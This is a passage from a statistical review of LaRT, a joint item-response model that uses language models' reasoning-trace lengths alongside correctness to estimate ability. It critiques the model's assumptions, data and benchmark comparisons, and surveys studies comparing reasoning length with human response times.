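The positive sums fix the direction of each scale. Reversing the sign of every τ and every φ would leave the predicted lengths unchanged but change ρ from −0.8 to 0.8. A reader who took τ for speed would then conclude that more able models write less. The sign of ρ can therefore be interpreted only after the researcher has fixed the direction of each scale.

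Because the condition applies to the sum, individual items can have a negative *a*, meaning that abler test takers are more likely to get them wrong. A few items in the data have a negative or near-zero *a*, and Xu and colleagues suggest wrong answer keys or grading errors as the cause. They consider LaRT's automatic adjustment for such items an advantage. But a wrong answer on an item with a negative *a* raises the ability estimate, so inspecting the item and correcting the key would be safer.

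Identifiability means only that unlimited data of the right kind would determine the parameters. The estimates may still be imprecise in a sample of this size, and the equations may still describe language models poorly.

### The data

Xu and colleagues generated their own model responses on four mathematics benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of widely varying difficulty. AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 come from American school competitions and have 100 items in total. AIME25 was the hardest for these models.

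The supplement lists 82 open-weight models, plus one more for MATH500 only. Most have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, but the list includes the much smaller GPT-2 from 2019 and two models with 34 billion. Some are reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B, and others are base models not trained to follow instructions.

Each model answered under two prompts. The zero-shot prompt contains only instructions to be clear and concise and to number the steps. The one-shot prompt includes one short worked example and does not ask for concision. After dropping test takers that answered nothing correctly, Xu and colleagues report 138 "LLMs", which is more than the 82 models on their list. Although they never say so, each model must therefore count as two test takers, one per prompt, which makes 164 before any are dropped. They report 140 for one of the MATH500 analyses, which also fits, since the extra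 model would add two.

A row in these tables thus describes a model under a particular prompt. If a model follows the request to be concise, its τ is higher in its zero-shot row than in its one-shot row. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive domains, similarly treats each pairing of a model with a thinking level as a separate examinee.

The other settings also affect the lengths. Xu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5 and a mild repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens already in its text. They found that without the penalty, some models repeated themselves until they reached the token limit. The penalty also applies to useful repetition, such as copying an equation to check it, so the lengths may differ from those in ordinary use.

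The token counts come from each model's own tokenizer. Nous Research found gaps of up to 13% between open-weight tokenizers. Counting 13% more tokens would lower τ by about 0.2 on items with φ = 0.6. In the example with 14 right answers out of 30, that would raise θ by only about 0.03.

### Runs that reached the limit

Each run was limited to 10,240 tokens. Xu and colleagues call this generous because the reference solutions in the MATH dataset rarely exceed 1,000 tokens. But reasoning traces also include failed attempts and checks, which reference solutions leave out. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens on AIME25, so many of its runs probably stopped at or near the limit.

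Neither the paper nor its supplement explains how runs that reached the length limit were handled. The length equation has no term for censoring, so these runs were either treated as complete traces or excluded. If they were treated as complete, the fit understates how long the slowest test takers' traces would have been on the hardest items.

A censoring term like the one for van der Linden's time equation would be fairly easy to add to LaRT. For a run that reaches the limit c, the term in LaRT's symbols is Φ((ω − φτ − ln c)/√λ). This has the same form as the probability of a correct answer, so the distribution of θ and τ would stay within the unified skew-normal family and could still be sampled exactly.

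Even if the lengths were modeled correctly, θ would still depend on the token limit, since unfinished runs presumably count as wrong. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested several models under different token budgets and found that their rankings reversed as the budget changed. LaRT estimates ability under a limit of 10,240 tokens, and a higher limit could well favor the models that write the most.

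### The lognormal form

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for using the lognormal distribution. Fewer than 1% of the traces are shorter than 10 tokens, and for large counts the lognormal approximates the usual count distributions, such as the Poisson. The second reason is weak because it addresses rounding to whole tokens, while the main concern is whether log lengths on an item form a single symmetrical hump after accounting for speed. A pile-up at the token limit would break this pattern, as would a mixture of normal runs and runs stuck in a loop.

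LaRT's robustness test doesn't show how long-tailed lengths or cut-off runs affect the model's estimates. The test simulated answers from a logistic curve and lengths from a Poisson distribution, then fitted LaRT without changing its assumptions. LaRT ranked test takers by θ more accurately than a correctly specified IRT model did. But the simulated lengths had a mean of about 800 tokens and a standard deviation of about 70, so nearly all fell between 600 and 1,000, whereas real traces range from a few hundred tokens to the limit. The test therefore shows only that LaRT tolerates the wrong curve for correctness and small departures from its assumed length distribution.

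Researchers who doubt that reasoning lengths are lognormal can use a proportional-hazards model, which Jin and colleagues describe as an alternative for human response times. It models the hazard, the rate at which people still working on an item finish it at a given moment. It needs no assumption about the overall shape of the time distribution, and it can handle unfinished items. However, LaRT's exact sampling would no longer apply, because it depends on the log lengths being normally distributed.

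### One correlation for all test takers

LaRT estimates a single ρ for each benchmark, and all four estimates are strongly negative, so more able test takers tended to write more. A single ρ implies that the same linear relation between ability and speed holds throughout the population. The population is very mixed, and a difference between groups can produce a strong correlation that exists in neither group.

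Suppose half the test takers are reasoning models with an average ability θ of 0.9 and an average speed τ of −0.9, and half are ordinary chat models with the opposite averages. Suppose also that ability and speed are unrelated within each group, and that each has a variance of 1 across all test takers. The overall correlation ρ is then −0.81. LaRT would rate a wordy reasoning model above a terse one with the same answers, even though length is unrelated to ability among reasoning models. Estimating ρ separately for reasoning models, chat models and base models would show whether this happens in the real data.

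The relation between output length and ability may also be nonlinear. *MME-Reasoning* (2025), a benchmark of logical reasoning for models that handle images as well as text, compared ten models and found that those with longer outputs tended to score higher, with diminishing returns. Taking the logarithm of length accounts for some of this, because each doubling then has the same effect. But if each doubling brings a smaller gain than the last, a single ρ will overestimate the ability of the models with the longest outputs.

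Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a common ρ may not fit models that reason at length on hard items and still get them wrong. They suggest a mixture model in which the distribution of lengths depends on whether the answer is right. But ρ describes differences between test takers. If one model's longer traces tend to end in wrong answers, that violates conditional independence, and a separate ρ for each group would not fix it.

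### Independence between related models

LaRT treats the test takers as independent draws from one population. But at least 27 of the 82 models are either Alibaba's Qwen models or other developers' models built on Qwen and carrying its name, and most models appear twice, once under each prompt. If all 138 rows came in pairs and the two rows for each model had a correlation of 0.9, they would estimate a population average about as precisely as 73 independent test takers.

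This doesn't necessarily bias the item parameters, but it makes them less certain than the number of rows suggests. It also weights the estimate of ρ towards the families with the most models. A random split of the rows can put the same model in both the training and test sets, which matters for any check of predictive accuracy. Xu and colleagues propose a multilevel extension that gives each family its own distribution of θ and τ. The two prompts would need a further level, in which a model's two rows share a value.

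Items can also depend on each other. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* points out that this can happen even though a language model has no memory of earlier questions. If two items test the same narrow skill, a model with that skill is more likely to get both right than its overall θ predicts. Its traces may also be unusually short on both.

### Other models that combine correctness and time

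As of late 2026, LaRT appears to be the only published model that fits language models' correctness and reasoning length together through correlated latent traits. The closest proposal is *Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability. One of its candidate theories is van der Linden's response-time model, in which speed can correlate with ability.

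Other studies combine a time or a length with correctness in different ways:

- **Human time as a measure of difficulty.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, predicts whether an AI system succeeds from how long the task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reanalyzes this kind of data with an IRT model in which human time and the task's family predict difficulty, with room for tasks that are harder or easier than their time suggests. Neither uses the time or tokens that the AI system itself took.
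- **Length analyzed in a separate step.** *GIM* fits an IRT model to correctness and only afterwards plots token use against the fitted difficulties. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) removes the effect of log length from statistics on a model's internal layers before it relates them to IRT difficulty. Both are easier to carry out than a joint fit, but the lengths have no influence on the ability estimates.
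- **Time until an agent stops.** *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models the chance that an AI agent ends its episode at each step, given that it has not done so already. Agents still going at step 20 count as censored, which is the treatment LaRT lacks. The model has no latent ability, and compares experimental conditions and model families instead.
- **A different second signal.** *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) pairs right and wrong answers with answer probabilities rather than lengths.

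Psychometricians also have joint models with a different structure, which nobody seems to have fitted to reasoning lengths. In the accumulator model of Jin and colleagues, a correct and an incorrect response compete, progressing at their own rates, and whichever finishes first determines both the answer and the time. Each person has a separate trait for each outcome, so right and wrong answers can take different amounts of time. Xu and colleagues considered this class of model but decided against it because it assumes a particular account of how the answer comes about.

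## Checking whether reasoning length improves the ability estimate

A joint model's ability estimate always takes reasoning length into account, but it may be no more accurate than an estimate from the answers alone. Research on human testing gives some reason to expect an improvement. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) models examiners' ratings of how hard each item was alongside their answers, much as psychometricians model response times. It notes that adding this kind of second response generally improves an IRT model's estimates. The size of the improvement depends on the correlation between ability and the trait underlying the second response, and its upper limit can be derived algebraically.

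### The most that length can add

The precision of an estimate is one over its variance. In an IRT model with a population variance of 1, ability θ has a precision of 1 before any answers come in, and each answer adds the item's information. If the answers add I_θ in total, the precision is 1 + I_θ. Xu and colleagues give the precision under LaRT as

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}+I_\theta$$

They read this off the information matrix for ability and speed together, which is

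$$\begin{pmatrix}\dfrac{1}{1-\rho^2}+I_\theta & -\dfrac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}\\[2ex] -\dfrac{\rho}{1-\rho^2} & \dfrac{1}{1-\rho^2}+I_\tau\end{pmatrix}$$

I_τ is the information about speed that the lengths provide, the sum of φ²/λ over the items. The top-left entry is the precision of θ for someone who already knows τ exactly. A researcher has to estimate τ from the lengths, and this uncertainty carries over to θ through the off-diagonal entries. To allow for it, one subtracts the square of the off-diagonal entry divided by the bottom-right entry, which leaves

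$$I_\theta+\frac{1+I_\tau}{1+(1-\rho^2)I_\tau}$$

With no length data, I_τ is 0 and this expression reduces to the IRT value, 1 + I_θ. As I_τ grows, the expression approaches the published formula from below. The gain over IRT is therefore ρ²I_τ/(1 + (1 − ρ²)I_τ), which cannot exceed ρ²/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = −0.8, the value in Xu and colleagues' main simulations, the ceiling is 1.78. The average discrimination in those simulations is 0.75. In a model that uses Φ, an item with that discrimination provides the most information, 0.36, when the test taker has a 50% chance of solving it. The lengths on a test, however many there are, can therefore add at most about as much information as five answers to well-matched items.

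The table assumes that every item has a = 0.75 and is well matched to the test taker, with φ = 0.6 and λ = 0.25 for the lengths.

| Items | Precision added by lengths | Fall in standard error | Fall if τ were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.49 | 13% | 15% |
| 30 | 1.67 | 6% | 7% |
| 100 | 1.74 | 2% | 2% |
| 500 | 1.77 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement in the ability estimate comes from the first few reasoning lengths. The published formula becomes accurate only on long tests, where the answers already provide so much information about ability that the lengths hardly matter. On a benchmark the size of MATH500, reasoning lengths add almost nothing to the estimate if the items' difficulty suits the test taker.

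The ceiling also drops quickly as the correlation weakens. At ρ = −0.4 it is 0.19, about half an answer, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 0.04. With the speed–ability correlation of 0.30 that van der Linden reports for the accountancy exam, the ceiling would be 0.10.

Lengths help more when the answers provide little information. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each of 30 items with a = 0.75, each answer adds only 0.07 to the information, and the lengths reduce the standard error by about 19%. By symmetry, the same holds for a model with a 98% chance on each item. Lengths are therefore most useful for models that fail or solve nearly everything, but the scores of these models also depend most on ρ being right.

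These gains are averages over the population, and using trace lengths can make the estimates worse for able models that write less than others of similar ability. Suppose a test taker with θ = 1 writes traces of average length, although ρ = −0.8 implies that most test takers of that ability write more. With 30 items like those in the worked example for LaRT (a = 0.8, b = −0.4), an estimate from the answers alone would be about 0.08 too low on average, because it shrinks towards the population mean. Adding the lengths would make it about 0.19 too low.

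Xu and colleagues' simulations agree with the algebra. LaRT estimated θ more accurately than IRT in every setting they tried, but its advantage narrowed as ρ moved from −0.8 to −0.2 and as the test grew from 20 items to 200. However, they generated the data from LaRT's equations, so length was related to ability in the way the model assumes. Their robustness test used a different curve for correctness and a different distribution for length, but it kept ρ at −0.8 and so also assumed a strong link between length and ability. Real data are needed to test whether language models show that link.

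### Four comparisons with plain IRT

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods in four ways on their own data and report an advantage for LaRT in all four.

| Comparison | Items | LaRT | IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting unseen answers | AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 (100 items) | 0.183 | 0.269 |
| Adaptive testing: distance from the full-data ability estimate | The same 100 items | Smaller at most test lengths | Larger at most test lengths |
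| Variance of ability across five splits, summed over test takers | MATH500 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| Distance of discriminations from the full-data values, with 50 test takers | 100 MATH500 items | 3.85 | 28.82 |
| The same, with 75 test takers | 100 MATH500 items | 5.67 | 5.51 |

The results are as published, but the objections below are inferences from the study's design and reported numbers. Nobody appears to have tested them by refitting the data.

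### Predicting unseen answers

The prediction test comes closest to measuring what users of an ability estimate want. Xu and colleagues fitted the item parameters on 100 randomly chosen test takers and kept the other 28 for testing. For each of these 28, they estimated ability from 80 of the 100 items and predicted the answers to the remaining 20, repeating this until they had predicted every item once. They measured error as the absolute difference between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not). LaRT had the lower error in all five rounds, but the gap varied from 0.013 to 0.156.

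An average reduction of 32% is too large for the precision formula to explain. With 80 well-matched items, the lengths would reduce the standard error of θ by about 3%, or by about 11% for a model with a 2% chance of answering each item correctly. Even if θ were known exactly, much of the prediction error would remain, because a model with a 60% chance of answering an item correctly still fails it 40% of the time. The improvement more likely comes from the item parameters. With only 100 test takers, IRT may produce extreme estimates for some items and so make confident predictions that are wrong. If the lengths help by preventing this, a different fitting method might do the same without them.

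Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Lost in Benchmarks?* how much the fitting method can matter. They collected the answers of 12 language models to items from 11 benchmarks and fitted a four-parameter IRT model, which adds a floor for guessing and a ceiling for flawed items. The IRT model predicted 72% of unseen answers correctly when fitted by maximum likelihood, and 80% when neural networks estimated the parameters of the same curve from the same answers. A similar improvement from LaRT would not, by itself, show that reasoning lengths contain information about ability, because it could come from the fitting method.

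Absolute error is also a poor measure for predicted probabilities. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving an item. Predicting 0.2 gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while predicting 0 gives only 0.20. Absolute error thus favors overconfident predictions, and the method with the lower error may not have the more accurate probabilities. Squared error avoids this problem, since its expected value is 0.16 for the correct prediction and 0.20 for the overconfident one. The logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual result also avoids it.

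A baseline that predicts failure on every item would also help, but Xu and colleagues do not report one. Its absolute error would equal the share of items solved, so it would have beaten LaRT if the test takers solved fewer than 18% of these hard items.

### Adaptive testing

In the second comparison, every test taker first received the same ten items. A program then chose each further item to give the most information about that test taker's ability, given the current estimate. Xu and colleagues measured how far each method's running estimates were from its own estimates from all 100 items. LaRT's running estimates were closer at most test lengths.

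In principle, LaRT chooses items as IRT does, by the information in their answers, because the term 1/(1 − ρ²) is the same for every candidate item. Any advantage over IRT must come from including reasoning lengths in the ability estimate or from better item parameters.

The problem is that each method was judged against its own full-data ranking. With φ = 0.6 and λ = 0.25, one length adds 1.44 to the information about speed, four times what a well-matched answer adds to the information about ability. Ranking models only by average log length would therefore come close to the full-data ranking after very few items, whether or not that ranking reflected ability. An estimate that partly depends on length will share some of this stability.

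A fair comparison needs a target that neither method produced. The researcher could stop both adaptive tests after 20 items and check which ability estimates better predict the answers to the other 80. If LaRT's estimates still predicted better under a suitable error measure, using reasoning lengths would have made a shorter test possible.

### Agreement across splits

For the third comparison, Xu and colleagues randomly divided MATH500 into five sets of 100 items and fitted both models to each set separately. They then computed the variance of each test taker's five ability estimates. Summed over the 138 test takers, this variance was 14% lower under LaRT than under IRT. The standard deviation of a typical test taker's estimates was 0.121 under LaRT and 0.130 under IRT.

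They present this as evidence of validity, which they define as consistent rankings across datasets. In psychometrics, agreement between parts of one test is called reliability, and Zhou and colleagues use the word this way when they compare the rankings from two halves of their test set. Validity concerns whether the score measures the intended quality, which consistent rankings alone don't establish.

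LaRT's variance is also lower partly because its ability estimate is roughly a weighted average of one estimate based on the answers and another based on the lengths, and the length-based estimate barely changes from one set of 100 items to the next. With ρ = −0.8 and 100 well-matched items per set, the extra weight on this stable component lowers the variance by about 9%, whether or not the lengths are an accurate guide to that test taker's ability. Variance within test takers is also an incomplete measure without the spread between them, since a method that gave every model the same score would have zero variance.

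Split-half agreement can also differ little between methods. Most of the IRT variants Zhou and colleagues tried had a rank correlation of 0.97 between halves, and their own method had 1.00. With 12 models there are 66 pairs to order, so this difference amounts to one pair of models that the two halves ranked in opposite orders.

Evidence of validity has to come from outside the test. Zhou and colleagues check whether model rankings based on a selection of items agree with human preferences. For mathematics, a researcher could estimate abilities from MATH500 with both LaRT and IRT, then check whether LaRT's estimates better predict correct answers on AIME25.

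### Item parameters from fewer models

Running a benchmark on many models is expensive, so a method that needs fewer models to calibrate the items would be useful. Xu and colleagues took the 100 most informative MATH500 items, put 140 test takers in random order and fitted both methods to the first 50, 75, 100 and 125 test takers. They again measured how far each method's estimates were from its own estimates with the full data.

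IRT broke down with 50 test takers. If every test taker with above-average ability solves an item and all the others fail it, the likelihood keeps rising as the discrimination parameter increases, so its estimate diverges. The easiness estimate also diverges on an item that nearly everyone solves or nearly everyone fails. LaRT also uses reasoning lengths to place each test taker on the ability scale, which makes perfect separation less likely.

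At 75 test takers, IRT was slightly closer to its target for both discrimination and easiness. At 100 and 125, LaRT was again closer, by 2% to 7%. LaRT's error rose from 3.85 at 50 test takers to 5.67 at 75, although more data should reduce it. A few items with extreme estimates probably account for most of the total distance, and the result would vary with the order of the test takers. Repeating the comparison with many random orders and reporting the median error per item would address both problems.

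A standard way to keep item parameter estimates finite without using lengths is to put a prior distribution on the parameters, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* does with normal priors. The infinite estimates suggest that Xu and colleagues' IRT baseline had no such priors, or only weak ones. The collapse at 50 test takers is therefore good evidence against fitting IRT without regularization, but weak evidence for using lengths.

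### A stricter test

A researcher who wants to know what reasoning lengths add to the ability estimate should first fit LaRT twice, once normally and once with ρ fixed at 0. The second fit is plain IRT, because speed can no longer affect the ability estimate. Both fits should use the same software and the same priors on the item parameters, so that differences in the results don't come from either.

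Each model family should be entirely in either the training data or the test data, so that both methods have to predict the answers of unfamiliar models.

Another useful check is to compare reasoning length with a simple label for reasoning models as predictors of ability. If the label improves predictions as much as the lengths do, the lengths were mostly a proxy for the type of model. Answer probabilities and repeated runs are other alternatives, and they may be a better use of effort than reasoning lengths.

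### Three Qwen3 models

Even a modest improvement in accuracy can change a leaderboard. Xu and colleagues found that models with longer traces generally ranked higher under LaRT than under IRT. They highlight three Qwen3 models, all tested on AIME25's 30 items with the zero-shot prompt. The last two columns show how these three rank against one another.

| Model | Right answers | Average length in tokens | IRT | LaRT |
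|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 15 | 5,168 | 1st | 2nd |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 14 | 5,922 | 2nd | 1st |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3rd | 3rd |

They attribute the Instruct model's rise to its using more computation. Qwen3-32B used much more and stayed last, which they take as a sign that LaRT balances length against the items' difficulty and discrimination.

Length alone may not explain the swap. The Instruct model wrote 15% more than the Thinking model. On 30 items like those in the worked example for LaRT, 15% more tokens would raise the ability estimate by about 0.03, while one more right answer would raise it by about 0.09, so the Thinking model would have stayed ahead. Real items differ in discrimination, and LaRT re-estimates the discriminations, so the swap probably also reflects which items each model solved. Keeping the item parameters fixed and adding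 only the lengths could isolate the effect of length.

All these differences are small compared with a standard error of roughly 0.26 on a 30-item test. Xu and colleagues warn that minor changes in the ability estimates can change ranks drastically, so they use abilities rather than ranks in their four comparisons. We cannot tell from these data which of the three models has the highest ability, whether or not the estimates include reasoning length.

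### How a tokenizer can change a score

A 15% gap in token counts can come from the tokenizer rather than from reasoning. Suppose two models write identical traces, but one model's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens. That model's log lengths are all higher by ln 1.2, or 0.18. With φ = 0.6, its latent speed τ is lower by 0.18/0.6 = 0.30. With ρ = −0.8, its expected ability is higher by 0.24 before its answers are taken into account.

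The answers then reduce this advantage. After 30 well-matched items, about 0.04 of it remains, and after 500, almost none. But if the model has a 98% chance of answering each of 30 items correctly, the answers provide so little information that about 0.13 remains. So differences between tokenizers matter most on short tests that are very easy or very hard for the models.

Nous Research found a gap of 13% among open-weight models, so a gap of 20% would be large but not implausible. Recounting the tokens in each trace with a common tokenizer would remove this problem, but it would not remove differences in writing style, which affect the score in the same way.

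### Whether length should affect scores

The statistical argument for using length is that an ability estimate predicts how a model would do on other items of the same kind, and leaving out information that improves the prediction makes it less accurate. Collecting the lengths requires no extra testing, since the model has to write the traces anyway. Xu and colleagues also point out that some items barely discriminate by correctness but discriminate considerably by length. These items add almost nothing to an IRT estimate based only on correctness.

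They think reasoning lengths could also be useful on saturated benchmarks, where the best models solve nearly everything and many give almost identical answers. They did not test this because their data cover only small and medium-sized open models.

The argument for using reasoning lengths is weakest on saturated benchmarks, although extra information is most appealing there. Because the answers provide so little information, the ranking would depend largely on a correlation estimated from other models, most of them less able. That correlation might not hold for the most able models. Xu and colleagues observe that some of the best models use less computation on simpler problems. On an easy benchmark, LaRT could give such a model a lower ability estimate because it solved everything quickly.

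The objection to letting length affect a score is that it can penalize the model people would rather use. If two models solve the same problems, a company would usually prefer the one that uses fewer tokens, because it is cheaper and faster. With a negative ρ, LaRT ranks that model lower. The ranking may be a reasonable prediction of which model would solve more new problems, but a leaderboard reader would be unlikely to guess that the cheaper model scored lower because it used fewer tokens.

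Using reasoning length to estimate ability also raises a question of fairness. An exam board that raised one student's mark because slower students tend to be more able would struggle to justify it to a faster student with identical answers. Developers of language models compete on these scores and could reasonably complain about a similar adjustment, even though the models themselves have no such claim to fair treatment.

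Developers would also have an incentive to make their models write more. On 30 items like those in the worked example, doubling the length of every trace raises the ability estimate by about 0.16, nearly as much as two more right answers. The incentive is strongest when evaluators score new models on items they have already calibrated, because one developer's padding then has no effect on ρ. If evaluators refitted the psychometric model after many developers had padded their traces, the correlation would probably weaken and the lengths would lose their value as evidence. The repetition penalty that Xu and colleagues used would not stop a model from adding checks and restatements in new words.

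Reporting ability and token use separately avoids these problems, and for a public ranking this seems worth the small loss of precision. Readers can see that two models solved the same items and that one used twice the tokens, and they can decide how much that matters to them. At ρ = −0.8, the loss is about 6% of the standard error with 30 well-matched items and 0.5% with 500.

Using trace lengths is easier to justify when nobody gains from a longer trace. A laboratory monitoring its own model during training with 10 or 20 items per check could reasonably use them, provided that they improve predictions of unseen answers in its own data. It would have to recheck ρ whenever training changed how much the model writes, since that change would otherwise look like a change in ability.

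## Testing whether longer reasoning marks a harder item

Reasoning lengths differ between items as well as between models. LaRT gives every item an average log length, ω, but a large ω may not mean that the item is hard. In one of the human tests that van der Linden collected, harder items tended to take less time. If longer reasoning does mark harder items, a benchmark builder could estimate the difficulty of a new question from a few traces, long before enough models had answered it to fit an IRT model. A company could also send the cases on which its model reasons longest to a person for review.

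Trace length alone can't show whether longer reasoning marks a harder item, because an item can produce a long trace without being hard. Researchers also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the trace, such as how long people take on the same items, how many operations a known algorithm needs to solve them, or how often test takers fail them. Even then, reasoning length can correlate with any of these measures for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

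### Human response times

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, which de Varda and colleagues published in *PNAS* in November 2025. Its main analysis compares people's response times with the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote on the same problems. The problems come from seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and the ARC challenge, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the correlation averaged 0.57 within tasks and was 0.97 across the seven task averages.

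The correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven tasks, so even if they were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the 95% interval would run from 0.80 to nearly 1. The tasks also differ in many ways besides difficulty. MIT News reports that arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while ARC took the most of both. When Hu and Wang repeated the comparison without ARC, intuitive judgment about written vignettes ranked highest, ahead of formal logic. Vignettes probably take people longer partly because there is more to read. The within-task figure is more relevant to judging which of two items in the same test is harder.

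Reading time also matters within a task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) reports a study of 120 people and 160 items, with about 30 people per item. Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story and asks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they" later have to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. Response time correlated at 0.67 with item length. If the length of a model's traces correlated at 0.5 with item length, say because the model restates the question, it would correlate at about 0.33 with response time even if the two had nothing else in common.

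Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which first remove the variation that prompt length predicts in both response time and reasoning length. These ranged from 0.23 (Qwen3-32B) to 0.55 (gpt-oss-120b) for seven reasoning models. The partial correlation was 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model instructed to think step by step, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The difference between these two was not significant, but Arthur's test treats the correlations as if they came from separate sets of items, and a paired test might have detected a difference. Still, some of the relation seems to exist without reasoning training.

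Averaging several runs per item strengthened the correlation:

| Model | One run at temperature 0 | Average of repeated runs | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.41 | 0.55 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.23 | 0.32 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 10 |

The gain for DeepSeek-R1 was not significant. Arthur attributes the gain from averaging to noise in single runs, which weakens any correlation. The size of the gain is about what this explanation predicts. If half the variance in one run's log length were noise, a true correlation of 0.57 would show up as 0.40 with one run and 0.56 with the average of 25. However, the repeated runs also used a higher temperature, which may account for part of the gain. Comparing one run with the average at the same temperature would separate the effect of averaging from that of temperature.

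In the best single-run result, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning lengths explain 35% of the variance in people's average response times, after allowing for noise in those averages. Most of the variation remains unexplained, so two items with traces of quite different lengths may take people about the same time.

### Setting the difficulty in advance

Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, decided beforehand which items should be hard. In the study, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other nothing offensive. It is harder when both contain the same slur, because the person has to weigh the topic, the replies and other context. People took 31% longer on same-slur pairs, and six reasoning models wrote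 51% to 306% more tokens. All the posts share a format and are similar in length, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain these increases.

For single pairs, the correlation between response time and reasoning length was only 0.15 to 0.19, depending on the model. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Only one person judged each pair, so each response time also reflects that person's reading speed, distraction and much else. Even a predictor that captured the main effects of every feature Davidson varied would correlate only about 0.26 with single response times.

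Averaging can inflate a correlation, so Davidson also grouped pairs at random into sets of the same size. The correlation stayed between 0.14 and 0.19. Grouping by slurs raised the correlation because the slurs made some pairs harder. Reasoning length in this experiment was a good guide to which kinds of decision are hard, but it poorly predicted whether a particular person would be slow on a particular pair. The models' choices matched the person's on only 51–63% of the pairs the models reasoned about longest, against 75–95% of those they reasoned about least. With two options, agreement at the lower end is close to chance, which supports using length to select cases for human review.

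Davidson's data also raise a doubt about the lognormal model. For five of the six AI models, the distribution of log lengths departed significantly from a single peak. But these distributions pool easy and hard pairs, which could produce two peaks even if the lengths on each item had only one. LaRT's assumption may therefore still hold for individual items, but this needs to be checked with repeated runs on each item.

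Human response time also depends on more than difficulty. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analyzed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further computation helped more. A position can be very hard and still get little time if thinking won't help. An exam item that most people abandon would also have a short average time, so a researcher should look at human accuracy alongside response time. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, adds that people and models can show the same correlation with difficulty across items while behaving in opposite ways on any one item.

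### The dispute in PNAS

In 2026 *PNAS* published three letters criticizing the study by de Varda and colleagues, with a reply to each. The letters raise different objections, and only some matter for using reasoning length as a sign of difficulty.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the trace and measured the effect on accuracy. They ran gpt-oss-120b on six of the tasks under five effort conditions, including one with no trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They also gave the model 12 sums with one- or two-digit numbers. People slowed down for the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about the same number of tokens for both kinds. Their explanation is that reasoning models reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer worked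 solutions.

Their precedent is Centaur, a language model that its developers proposed as an aid to theories of human cognition. Centaur predicted human behavior well in many experiments, but it also repeated 256 digits perfectly in a memory test, which no ordinary person could do.

The accuracy result bears on whether models need the extra tokens, not on whether they produce more of them on harder items. A trace could be longer on those items without helping the model. Accuracy also has little room to improve on items the model already solves without a trace, and Arthur found that higher effort increased correctness on the hardest third of the abductive items. The result on sums is more damaging because human response times and trace lengths imply different orders of difficulty, but it rests on 12 very easy problems. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that trace length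 follows several dimensions of arithmetic complexity and that the long traces for trivial sums reflect a floor effect.

The explanation from training data is harder to dismiss. If it is right, length will mark difficulty on problems like those in the training data but may not on others. Davidson replies that developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions rather than imitation, and that the moderation task has no correct answers for a model to learn. Davidson concedes that models may have picked up a general habit of reasoning longer about ambiguous comparisons. That habit would be enough for a benchmark builder if it carried over to the builder's own items.

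In a letter, Hu questions whether the tokens represent the computation. A trace might be a scaffold, text that helps the model produce the next piece of text without describing how it arrives at the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace does not have to be faithful for its length to track the effort of human thinking. This seems right for counting tokens, but it does not justify scoring the steps in a trace. Dujmović argued, by comparing a bird with a car, that similar behavior in two systems does not show that they work in the same way. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim only that people and models both spend more effort where problems demand more. Psychometric use requires even less, since an item parameter only has to predict responses.

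### Changing the effort setting

Hu, who wrote one of the letters, then tested with Wang whether the match between reasoning lengths and human times depends on how much effort the user requests. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The match hardly changed, with an average within-task correlation of about 0.51 and a correlation across task averages of 0.89 at every setting.

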